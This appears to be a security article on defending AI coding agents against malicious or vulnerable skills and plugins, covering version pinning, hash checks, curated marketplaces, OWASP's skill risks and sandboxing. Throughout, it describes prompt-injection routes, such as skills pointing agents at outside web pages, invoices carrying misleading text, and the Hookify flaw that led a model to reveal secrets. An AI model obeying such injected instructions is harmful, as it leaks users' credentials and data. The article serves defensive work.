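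The companies said little about the flaw in public. OpenAI's list of changes for Codex mentions the new check. Anthropic's notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 contain nine items, on subjects such as connection problems and scrolling, and none mentions it. Digital Matters found no public security advisory from any of the four companies and no CVE number, the standard identifier for tracking known software flaws.

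Saying nothing in June was defensible, since a clear description would have helped attackers while Codex was still vulnerable. By late September AIR had published the details, so staying silent no longer protected anyone. A company whose security software finds outdated programs by CVE number would still have received no alert about Plugin4Shell.

### When to compare hashes

The repaired agents compare versions during installation. This confirms that the right files arrived, but the files can still change afterwards. The self-altering skills in *SkillHarm*, for example, would pass a hash check on arrival.

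An agent could catch such a change by recalculating the hash of the installed folder each time it loads the skill. For a small folder, this takes a fraction of a second. Skills that save settings or notes in their own folder would trigger false alarms, so they would need to save them elsewhere. The agent must also store the approved hash where the skill can't write to it, because otherwise the skill could change both its files and the hash and still pass the check.

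People who install skills without a marketplace can do a simpler version of this by hand. They can keep a copy of the folder they reviewed, block the agent from writing to it, and compare any later copy with it before using the later one.

### The price of pinning

Pinning a skill to one version blocks good changes as well as bad ones. If an author discovers that a skill exposes passwords and fixes the flaw, users who pinned the old version remain vulnerable until they update the pin. Vulnerable skills are far more common than malicious ones, so missing a fix is likely to happen far more often than an attack through an update.

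Delaying an update can leave a weakness unfixed, but many weaknesses are minor, and an attacker usually has to find and exploit one before it does harm. A malicious update can steal passwords as soon as the agent uses it. For a skill that can reach valuable data, a short delay to review the update is therefore usually the smaller risk.

Deciding how long to wait is harder. Accepting an update only after it has been public for a fixed number of days protects a company if somebody discovers that the update is malicious within that time. In the Paperclip campaign, a company could have avoided the malicious Python packages by waiting one day, but it would have had to wait more than three weeks to avoid the malicious skills.

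Waiting is therefore a poor substitute for reading the changes. A reviewer who compares the new version with the pinned one may need to read only a few lines, and can approve a genuine security fix the day it appears. Every changed web address deserves close attention, because a short edit can let a different website control the agent.

If a pinned skill turns out to have a serious weakness, a company can often switch it off until somebody has reviewed the fix. Doing without a skill for formatting reports for a day or two is an inconvenience, but a company can seldom do without an operating system or a web browser for that long.

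The agent itself differs from a downloaded skill because it comes from a known company and every plugin pin depends on it. The Claude Code release that fixed Plugin4Shell was available three months before AIR published the details, so customers who routinely installed updates were safe by then without knowing about the flaw. A company that had kept an older version of Claude Code to avoid surprises would have remained exposed, and would have found no reason in the release notes to update quickly.

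## Pre-selected skills: how an approved collection works

Pinning keeps an agent on one version of a skill, but somebody first has to decide that the version is safe. Under pre-selection, people review skills in advance, and agents may use only approved ones. Trail of Bits, which got malicious test skills past every scanner it tried, advises organisations to build such collections and to avoid public marketplaces for any agent that does sensitive work. Existing collections differ in who reviews the skills, how updates get in, and whether an agent can still install other skills.

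### Three collections and their gaps

Trail of Bits' staff use the firm's *Curated Skills Marketplace*, and anyone else can use it too. Anthropic's *Manage plugins for your organization* explains how business customers can run a collection inside Claude. Posit, which makes software for data scientists, sells Package Manager, which companies already used to distribute approved R and Python packages. Posit added plugins to it in June 2026, according to the company's *NEW support for distributing AI Agent Plugins in Package Manager*.

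| | Trail of Bits | Anthropic | Posit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The firm's staff | The account's owners, or members they authorise | Administrators, and anyone they allow to publish |
| What they check | All code, including every line of scripts and hooks | Up to the customer | Up to the customer |
| How updates enter | Through a new review, except in approved outside marketplaces | By upload, or from the customer's private repository | By upload, or by automatic copying from another repository |
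| Can the agent install anything else? | Company policy forbids it | Not if the owner closes every other route | Depends on the agent's own settings |

Trail of Bits reads skills the most thoroughly. An employee who finds a skill in an unapproved place submits it with a link to the original and a list of any changes. Colleagues then read its scripts and its hooks, which are commands that run automatically, for example when a session starts. But staff can also install skills directly from ten approved marketplaces, and the list doesn't specify versions. Six belong to Trail of Bits, Anthropic or OpenAI, and four to other developers. A changed skill in one of those four can therefore reach an employee before any colleague has read it. This falls short of the firm's own advice to pin exact versions and control who can update them.

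Anthropic's system is stronger on control than on review. The owner of a business account decides whether each plugin is compulsory, installed by default, available to install, or hidden. Members can submit their own plugins for approval. The setup instructions describe no security scan, but they advise owners to read a plugin's hooks before making it compulsory, because in Claude Code they run on every member's computer. Owners can also vary these settings by group. Someone in two groups gets the more permissive setting, so an owner who wants to block a plugin has to hide it from the whole organisation and then make exceptions.

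An owner can set a list that restricts which outside marketplaces members add, although Anthropic's own are always available. In the Claude apps, marketplaces that members added earlier stay until someone removes them, and members can still upload plugin files unless the owner switches off uploads separately. PromptArmor notes that Claude Code also checks the list at every installation and update, so a marketplace added earlier can't supply anything new unless the list allows it. GitHub (2026) released a preview of the same kind of list for Copilot in June.

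By default, Claude updates the plugins automatically when the customer's private repository changes. Anthropic's instructions are inconsistent on whether this includes changes that someone makes directly on GitHub without a review. An owner should assume it does and require a second person's approval for every change. The private repository can also list plugins whose files are in a stranger's public repository. Copying those files into the private repository is safer than linking to them.

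The main strength of Posit's Package Manager is that a company can point its agents at a dated snapshot of the whole collection, in which the files stay the same. But Posit's *AI Agent Plugins* warns that Package Manager "does not vet, sign, or sandbox plugin contents." Anyone with permission to publish can have it copy skills from an outside repository straight into the collection, and by default it also copies every later change. Posit advises customers to copy only repositories that they or a trusted vendor control, and to accept only marked releases. According to Posit's *Installing AI Agent Plugins*, an administrator fills in any approval status or risk score that users see beside a plugin.

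A company could combine the three approaches. Its staff could read skills as Trail of Bits does, store the approved files in Package Manager, and use Claude Code's list to block everything else.

### One skill from request to withdrawal

Suppose a finance team wants to use invoice-check, a hypothetical skill that a stranger has published on GitHub. Its script reads suppliers' invoices and checks the totals, and its instructions send the agent to a web page for current tax rates.

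The reviewer first asks what the team needs and whether a confirmed skill already does it. If none does, the reviewer looks for the author's original repository, because a copy under another account could contain anything. The reviewer also checks who runs the web page and finds that it is on the author's own site, not the tax authority's.

Next, the reviewer reads every file. In August 2026 the software company Red Hat published a guide to securing Claude Code plugins that lists warning signs. These include instructions to access data outside the task, send data off the computer, or follow the skill over the user's request, as well as instructions placed in parts that people tend to skim, such as setup notes. Legitimate skills contain many of the same things, so the reviewer has to judge whether the skill's purpose explains them. Invoice-check has to open invoices, but its script searches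 the user's entire documents folder, which its purpose doesn't explain.

The script also needs outside packages. Nesbitt (2026), in *skills registry threat models*, points out that one skill can install packages through several package managers at once, from a list the user never read. The reviewer records each package and its exact version, then scans them for known malware and weaknesses. Scanners miss a good deal, so a clean result can't replace the reading.

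The reviewer then tests invoice-check on made-up invoices, a few with deliberate errors, and records which files it opens and which addresses it contacts. The errors test whether the skill does its job, because a skill that steals nothing but overlooks a wrong total is still useless to the finance team. Nesbitt (2026), in *package security defenses for ai agents*, recommends separating installation from use: one step fetches packages and checks them against an approved list, and the agent then works in a sandbox built from those packages.

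The trial shows that the script needs only the invoices and the tax rates. The reviewer limits it to one folder, copies the rates from the tax authority into the skill and deletes the link, so the skill no longer needs the internet. This also reduces the risk from invoices, since a supplier could send one containing text meant to mislead the agent. In an April draft, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) describes a skill as especially dangerous if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Invoice-check needs the first two to do its job, but the reviewer can rule out outside communication as long as the agent has no other tool for sending data, such as email.

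The reviewer repeats the trial with the edited files and only then records their hash. A hash of the original files would identify a version that the team shouldn't use, but it is still worth keeping because the team can use it to check whether the original has changed. Microsoft's *plugin marketplace* describes how Azure SRE Agent, an agent for running cloud systems, uses hashes to check installed skills for changes at their source.

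Once a second person approves the result, invoice-check becomes a confirmed skill. Red Hat advises at least one approving review for every change and two for sensitive files. It allows no exceptions for senior staff, because attackers most want to steal accounts that can skip the rules.

When tax rates change, somebody updates the table and a colleague checks the new figures. When the original author publishes an improvement, a reviewer reads the changes and decides whether the team needs them. Neither job should take long, but someone has to be responsible for each.

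If a serious flaw turns up later, the company has to find out who is affected. Anthropic's inventory shows owners how many people have used each plugin in the past 30 days. Deleting a skill from a collection may not stop its use. In Posit's product, snapshots protect users from bad updates, but those from before the deletion still supply the deleted version, so administrators also have to move every affected agent to a newer snapshot.

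### What makers and OWASP advise

Anthropic's *use plugins in claude* tells users to install plugins only from sources they trust. It warns that a plugin may include a server that runs on the user's computer with the same permissions as any other program. The advice is sound, but it doesn't help a user who misjudges the source, as people did when they installed TrojanPony's copies of familiar skills.

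OWASP's list of the ten main risks from agent skills is more specific. Version 1.0 appeared on 17 August 2026 with sample code for signing, sandboxing and pinning, according to *The skill layer is a dependency problem without a lockfile*, an article from the security company Mend. The names and ratings in the table below come from Ankerholz (2026), *Top 10 Agentic Skills Risks from OWASP*. The last column adds what an approved collection can do about each risk.

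| Risk | OWASP's rating | What an approved collection can do |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | Critical | Reject them, if reviewers recognise them |
| Supply chain compromise | Critical | Keep approved copies out of an attacker's reach |
| Over-privileged skills | High | Remove needless access before approval |
| Insecure metadata, such as a false publisher or description | High | Check both against the original and the files |
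| Untrusted external instructions | High | Store a reviewed copy of the outside page |
| Weak isolation | High | Nothing; this needs a sandbox |
| Update drift | Medium | Pin versions and review changes |
| Poor scanning | Medium | Have people read what scanners misjudge |
| No governance | Medium | Provide an approval process and a record of what is in use |
| Cross-platform reuse | Medium | Review the skill again for each agent |

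The medium rating for a lack of governance seems too low. A company that doesn't know which skills its employees have installed can't do much about most of the other risks on the list.

In the April draft, OWASP named digital signing and behavioural scanning as the main remedies for malicious skills. But criminals can sign their own skills, so signing protects users only if somebody has decided which signers to accept, which is a form of pre-selection.

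### Does Agent Plugins 1.0 require signatures or hashes?

Agent Plugins 1.0 is a common package format for skills and for servers that supply agents with tools, so an author no longer has to package the same skill separately for each agent. GitHub, AWS, Microsoft, OpenAI, Vercel and Anysphere (maker of the coding agent Cursor) published it on 6 August 2026, according to GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026). Google joined as a maintainer the same day.

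The Agent Plugins specification requires neither signatures nor hashes. Each plugin has a file that describes it, and of the ten permitted fields, only the plugin's name and the version of the specification it follows are compulsory. The author's name is optional. There is no field for a signature or a hash, and if an author adds one, agents must report it, ignore it and load the plugin. An agent maker may define its own signature field in a section for extensions, but other agents would ignore it.

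The missing hash matters less than the missing signature, because a hash is only useful if it is kept outside the plugin, such as in a company's catalogue. According to Anthropic's *plugin marketplaces*, catalogue entries for Claude Code can already name an exact version by its hash. Red Hat is therefore wrong to write that the marketplace system offers no way to pin a version, though an entry without a hash isn't protected. A signature could be distributed with the plugin, because an attacker would need the author's private key to forge a new one. A common signature format would have let every compatible agent check signatures in the same way.

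The specification requires agents to reject any file path in a plugin that leads outside the plugin's own folder, but it warns that such rules "do not sandbox a plugin subprocess." A program the plugin starts can still read whatever the user can read, unless the agent's maker prevents it.

A plugin's servers also get a separate data folder, which the agent must preserve when the plugin updates. Keeping changeable data there makes it easier to check the plugin's own files against a hash. But the specification also recommends the folder for installed packages and generated code, so a plugin can pass a hash check and still run code the hash doesn't cover. Administrators who withdraw a plugin should also delete its data folder, because the specification lets agents leave it in place.

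These omissions are deliberate. Kirschner (2026) writes in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins*, on behalf of the standard's steering committee, that each agent's maker decides on permissions, approval prompts, sandboxing, signatures and updates. A narrow standard is easier for competitors to agree on, but the same plugin can then have different safeguards in different agents. This already happens with plugins in Claude Code's older format. Claude Code runs their hooks on the user's computer, while Posit's assistant only displays them. A company that has approved a plugin for one agent should check it again before allowing it in another agent.

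### Objections to an approved list

Review takes time and leaves far fewer skills to choose from. Trail of Bits' collection had 29 plugins in November 2026, according to the directory entry *trailofbits/skills-curated*, while skills.sh lists about a million skills. The firm's staff can also use the ten approved marketplaces. Writing skills in-house replaces much of the choice that an approved list takes away. Guido reports in *How we made Trail of Bits AI-native (so far)* that the firm's own repositories contained 201 skills for a company of 140 people.

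Whether a review is worth the time depends mostly on how many people will use the skill. If reviewing invoice-check takes three hours and the skill saves twelve people ten minutes a week each, the team recovers the time in a week and a half. A person working alone would need 18 weeks, and would often do better to write a short skill or do without one.

Red Hat admits that reviewing everything creates friction and can feel like a formality on a small project. Neither Red Hat nor Trail of Bits reports how long reviews take or how many malicious skills they have stopped, so their recommendations rest on argument and experience. Guido, Trail of Bits' chief executive, reports that on some projects the company's auditors went from finding about 15 bugs a week to 200 with the help of agents. This suggests that a company can use agents heavily while keeping an approved list, but it doesn't measure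 how much the list slows work or what it prevents.

Reviewers also make mistakes. A popular GitHub collection accepted AIR's test skill, and Red Hat describes a weakness that Pluto Security found in Hookify, a plugin in Anthropic's official marketplace. Hookify passed text from a project's folder to the agent as trusted instructions, so anyone who could plant a file in the project could steer the agent. All five of Pluto's test files led Claude Opus 4.6 to reveal secrets. Anthropic closed the report, arguing that users confirm they trust a folder before the agent works in it. That is a weak answer, because people often open a project to find out whether it is any good. Trail of Bits also approved Anthropic's marketplace as a whole, along with nine others.

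Even an imperfect review lowers the risk considerably. Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed that 0.16% of the skills in their audit were malicious. At that rate, a company that picks 100 skills at random has about a 15% chance of getting at least one malicious skill. If reviewers catch four out of five malicious skills, the chance of approving at least one falls to about 3%. A second reviewer would reduce it further, but by less than another four-fifths if both tend to miss the same things.

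A trusted publisher can be compromised after approval. Endor Labs' *agent-framework compromised* reports that attackers published two releases of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, with code that stole access keys for Microsoft's cloud services and GitHub. A company that had approved everything from Microsoft would have accepted both, while one that approved exact versions would have stayed on the older release until somebody had looked at the new ones.

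Rules about versions only help if the software enforces them. *Unfinished Work in Package Security* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that in May 2026 a contributor to Nx, a tool for managing large software projects, installed a malicious package 77 minutes after it was published. The project had set a seven-day waiting period for new packages, but its package manager was too old to support the setting and skipped the check. Credentials stolen in the attack contributed to a malicious release of Nx's own editor extension a week later. A company can test for this failure by trying to install a harmless skill that isn't on its approved list.

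Employees may also bypass the list. Guido expects that people encouraged to use skills will "install random stuff" unless they have a safe source. Technical restrictions stop most of this, but a skill is largely text, and an employee can always paste its instructions into a conversation. People have less reason to do that if they can request a skill easily and get an answer within a day or two.

### Using a sandbox instead

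The main alternative to pre-selection is to let agents use unconfirmed skills only in a sandbox that contains no passwords or keys. A password stealer then has nothing to steal, and a skill that deletes or encrypts files can damage only the copies in the sandbox. Discarding the sandbox after the task also removes anything the skill installed to keep itself running. Against the kind of malware in ClawHavoc and TrojanPony, a well-built sandbox may protect better than a reviewer, because it works even if nobody recognises the attack.

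Trail of Bits uses both. Its staff can choose from several sandboxes, which Guido considers necessary for agents that work without asking permission for each action. He says their main limit is that an agent can always reach the data it is working on. For sensitive clients, the firm therefore gives its agents no web access. This makes it much harder for a malicious skill to send a client's code to an outsider, but Guido calls the method a blunt instrument because it also prevents the agent from looking anything up.

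A sandbox doesn't make the skill's output correct. An unreviewed version of invoice-check could approve a false invoice without contacting anyone, and the finance team would then pay it. Output can also do damage once it leaves the sandbox, for example if the agent writes a harmful program there and somebody runs it on an ordinary computer.

Many tasks require credentials. An agent that answers customers' emails needs access to an email account, and the sandbox can't distinguish a reply the user wanted from one an attacker wanted. Narrower permissions limit the damage. The agent could have an account that can write drafts but not send them, so that a person sees each message before it is sent. For a task that only reads from a database, it could have a read-only key.

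A sandbox without credentials is enough when the data is public or disposable, the task needs no account, and the user can check the result. For example, a user can check a chart of public rainfall figures by comparing a few points with the original table. Somebody should review a skill before it handles invoices, customer records or software that other people will run. The agent should still run the reviewed skill in a sandbox, with only the access it needs, in case the reviewer missed something.
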